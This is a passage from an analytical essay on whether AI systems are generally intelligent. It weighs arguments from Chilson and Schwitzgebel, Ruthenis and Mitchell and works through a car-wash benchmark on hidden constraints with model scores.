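4. AI systems work very differently from people, so they will probably have an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which makes them *strange intelligences*.
5. So even a very capable AI system will sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy.
6. So a failure of this kind doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. Equally, success at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has it.

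In support of the third step, they imagine a formula that gives some system an intelligence of 3.56. There will always be another formula, about equally plausible, that gives a very different number. They also point out that people achieve their goals in only a small range of environments. Our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea, and we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

Optical illusions support the last step. People badly misjudge the lengths of lines, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Image-recognition programs have their own illusions. For example, changes too small for a person to see can make a program mislabel a picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. Such a program may have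 a workable method that fails in different cases from ours.

The third step still allows some comparisons. If one system is at least as good as another at every kind of task and better at some, it ranks higher under any sensible weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They also say that generality is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Someone who asks about the human range has chosen those goals, but not how to weight them.

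A single scale loses the most information when abilities are only weakly related. In the factor analyses, language models' abilities were often strongly related, but in Krakauer's data, scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. One number can therefore rank models fairly well, but it can't show whether a model's weakest ability is good enough to use.

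### What would count against generality

If defenders of a model can attribute every failure to strangeness, no evidence could show that the model isn't general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by limiting their claim to failures on "a single task or small range of tasks", but they don't say how many failures would be enough to show that a model isn't general.

How strongly a failure counts as evidence depends on how someone found it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a general system fails 5% of easy everyday tasks, a narrower one fails 40%, and we initially think a model is equally likely to be either. If the model then fails one easy task drawn at random, the probability that it is general drops from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%, so even one failure found this way can be strong evidence.

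Now suppose people try 100 easy questions and post a failure online if they find one. A general system would fail at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and the narrower one almost certainly would. The post therefore leaves the probability that the system is general at about 50%. Most of the famous chatbot failures came to light this way, so the conclusion of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument holds for them, but it would be wrong about a failure on a task that someone had chosen at random.

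Several results would count against generality even by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition. One is a high failure rate on randomly drawn everyday tasks. Another is failure at an entire kind of goal, such as anything that depends on what a client said last week, because that narrows the range of goals the model can achieve. For problem-solving steps, the most damaging result would be that a model kept repeating a blocked plan after someone had explained why it couldn't work.

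### One capacity or many

Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that general intelligence has no degrees, so a system either has it or lacks it. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation. A programming language that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't do some things that every Turing-complete language can.

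Ruthenis thinks people have a similar property, because they can learn to reason about anything that follows rules. A ball behaves differently from the particles it is made of, and a plot follows different rules from grammar, yet people master all of these. He says that with pen and paper, people's only remaining limits are on size. He also thinks that any agent in a world too large to fit in its mind needs this ability, since it can't know what it will have to understand next.

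In Ruthenis's view, the language models of 2023 had no such capacity. If a prompt gives the value of a variable with a nonsense name, a model can use it in a sum. He explains this as filling in a blank in a ready-made module for equations. More abstract modules, for mathematics or literary analysis, would work the same way. A model with enough modules could answer almost any prompt, but it couldn't make a new module.

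One reader replied that very simple systems can be Turing-complete, so if intelligence is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold decades ago. The reader also said that people once thought planning and language required a general core, and that engineers then built systems that did both without one. Ruthenis answered that if there were no such thing as true generality, we would see octopuses succeed with plans we couldn't understand. The absence of such plans is weak evidence for true generality, because understanding a plan is usually much easier than devising it. For example, many people can follow a chess master's explanation of a move they would never have found.

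Even if Ruthenis is right, we could infer little about the goals a system can achieve from knowing that it has the capacity. He accepts that a system could have it in a weak form and still rely mostly on ready-made modules, and that outside tests could hardly distinguish this system from one without it. His view matters more for problem-solving steps, because it predicts that language models can't develop new methods. GPT-6 Astra invented shorthand and programs for unfamiliar games, which is some evidence against that prediction, though he could reply that the games resembled others in its training. The only test he calls definitive is inventing a new field of science, which he admits is too much to ask.

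*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that disagreements like this one affect how researchers interpret the same data. It uses *realists* for people who think intelligence is a single capacity, measurable in any system. *Pluralists* think there are many capacities, each tied to its own context, and that no common measure covers them.

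| Result | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve at many tasks | Progress towards one general ability | Better performance on particular benchmarks |
| A model does well in many subjects | One ability lies behind the scores | The training text had useful patterns in each subject |
| A model fails at something easy | A missing part that engineers can add | A basic difference from human thought |

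These labels help us find hidden assumptions, but they don't predict what someone will conclude about language models. Ruthenis is a thorough realist, and he denied that the models of 2023 were general. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, whom Oldenburg and colleagues also class as realists, called GPT-4 an early form of AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale, as pluralists do, but they think a highly intelligent system can still fail in odd ways.

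Evidence can settle part of the dispute. If engineers can repair an odd failure by adding a missing part, it should disappear as models improve and not return when testers change the wording. If the failure comes from a basic difference, it should persist or reappear in similar tasks. Testers can also measure the variety of a model's goals without a common scale of intelligence. A strict pluralist may refuse to compare a model's intelligence with a translator's, but can still check whether each produced a usable translation.

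### The sceptical reading of jaggedness

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers uneven performance a much more serious fault. In her essay for The Yale Review, she argues that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. One of her examples is a problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are small, but they still count, so the total is 190. Apple's researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse when a problem contained an irrelevant detail like this.

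A model that beats its rivals at both mathematics and science may still solve one problem and fail the next when the wording changes. The strong correlations between models' test scores don't rule this out, because they only show how models compare with one another.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that such gaps are troublesome because users can't see where they are. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Suppose a model answers 90% of requests correctly, and all its mistakes involve tables. Users then only need to check the tables. If the same number of mistakes could be anywhere, users must check everything, and the model doesn't help with any goal for which checking takes as long as doing the work. Unpredictable gaps can therefore narrow the range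 of goals a model is useful for by more than you would expect from its failure rate.

Mitchell also objects that jobs aren't collections of separate tasks, since people must understand how the tasks fit together. That is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean when judging whether a model can do a job. She concludes that if these systems have internal models of the world, those models are unlike ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree, because they expect AI to be strange. Strangeness alone doesn't show that a system serves fewer goals or finds fewer steps, so each failure should be examined individually.

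### Four questions to ask about a failure

- **Does it recur?** A tester should repeat the question and also change its details, to tell a slip from a gap.
- **Does it survive a better prompt or harness?** If general advice fixes the problem, the model had the ability but didn't use it. Advice that gives away the answer doesn't count.
- **Do people fail there too?** A failure that is just as common among people can't show that a model is less general than they are.
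- **Does it block other goals?** Miscounting the letters in a word rarely spoils anything else, whereas forgetting a client's instructions can spoil almost any long job.

The last question should count most, because the criterion concerns the range of things a system can achieve. The first two mainly help identify the failure.

### The car wash

In February 2026, someone asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that readers connected this with the *frame problem*, the old AI puzzle of how a system can tell which of countless unstated facts matter.

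Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested ten models on 100 everyday choices with a hidden constraint of this sort. They also gave each model a version in which a small edit removed the constraint. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model that always recommends driving gets the first version right without having thought about the car. Li and colleagues therefore calculate

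S = pA − pR

where pA is how often the model acts on the constraint when it applies, and pR is how often it does so after the edit has removed it. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always recommends driving scores 0.

| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
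| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

GPT-5.4's failure recurs when something, like the car, has to be at the destination. It chose correctly in only 47% of such cases, and in about 61% on a separate set of prompts that allowed free answers.

A further experiment with seven open models suggests a possible reason for such errors. Six of them recommended walking to a nearby car wash, and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Needing the car there made them more inclined to recommend driving at every distance, but not enough for them to recommend it when the car wash was close. The models seem to add together two rules of thumb, one about distance and one about the car, although the experiment measured only their answers, not how they computed them.

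Li and colleagues tried asking GPT-5.4 to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into steps. None of these prompts raised S by more than 0.001, and listing conditions lowered it by 0.044 because the model then applied more constraints that weren't there. These scores are averages over every kind of constraint, so the model could still have improved somewhat on the car-wash kind.

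A prompt did change another model's answers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with a structured prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 and noted every time that the car had to be there. When the same prompt was part of a commercial product's much longer instructions, the model was right at most 30% of the time. The test had no gift-card version, so it can't show whether the prompt made the model too ready to recommend driving.

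People fail too, but less often than GPT-5.4 does. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive, which was better than 48 of the 53 models. Many of those people may have answered carelessly. Li and colleagues' raters did much better, but the comparison favours them because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed. Even so, 47% is far below that level of agreement.

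Among other goals, the failure affects errands such as getting new tyres or filling a tank. Across all ten models, performance was much better when the constraint was of another kind, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service. GPT-5.4's opposite error, acting on a constraint that isn't there, may do more damage. For example, an assistant might hire a van to move a lamp. GPT-5.4 made this error 31% of the time, against 10% for the raters, and the models as a group made it about equally often with every kind of constraint.

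A choice between two options also can't show whether a model would recover from a wrong choice. A person who arrived at the car wash on foot would notice the mistake and go back for the car. An agent that had to carry out the whole errand might do the same, in which case the failure would delay the errand by a few minutes but not prevent it.

On this evidence, the failure counts moderately against the variety of GPT-5.4's steps, because the model often doesn't adjust its plan to a relevant unstated fact. It counts less against the variety of its goals, and very little against language models in general, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also recommended driving in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 1 models*, but this was a single answer given months after the question had spread online, so the question may have been in its training data.
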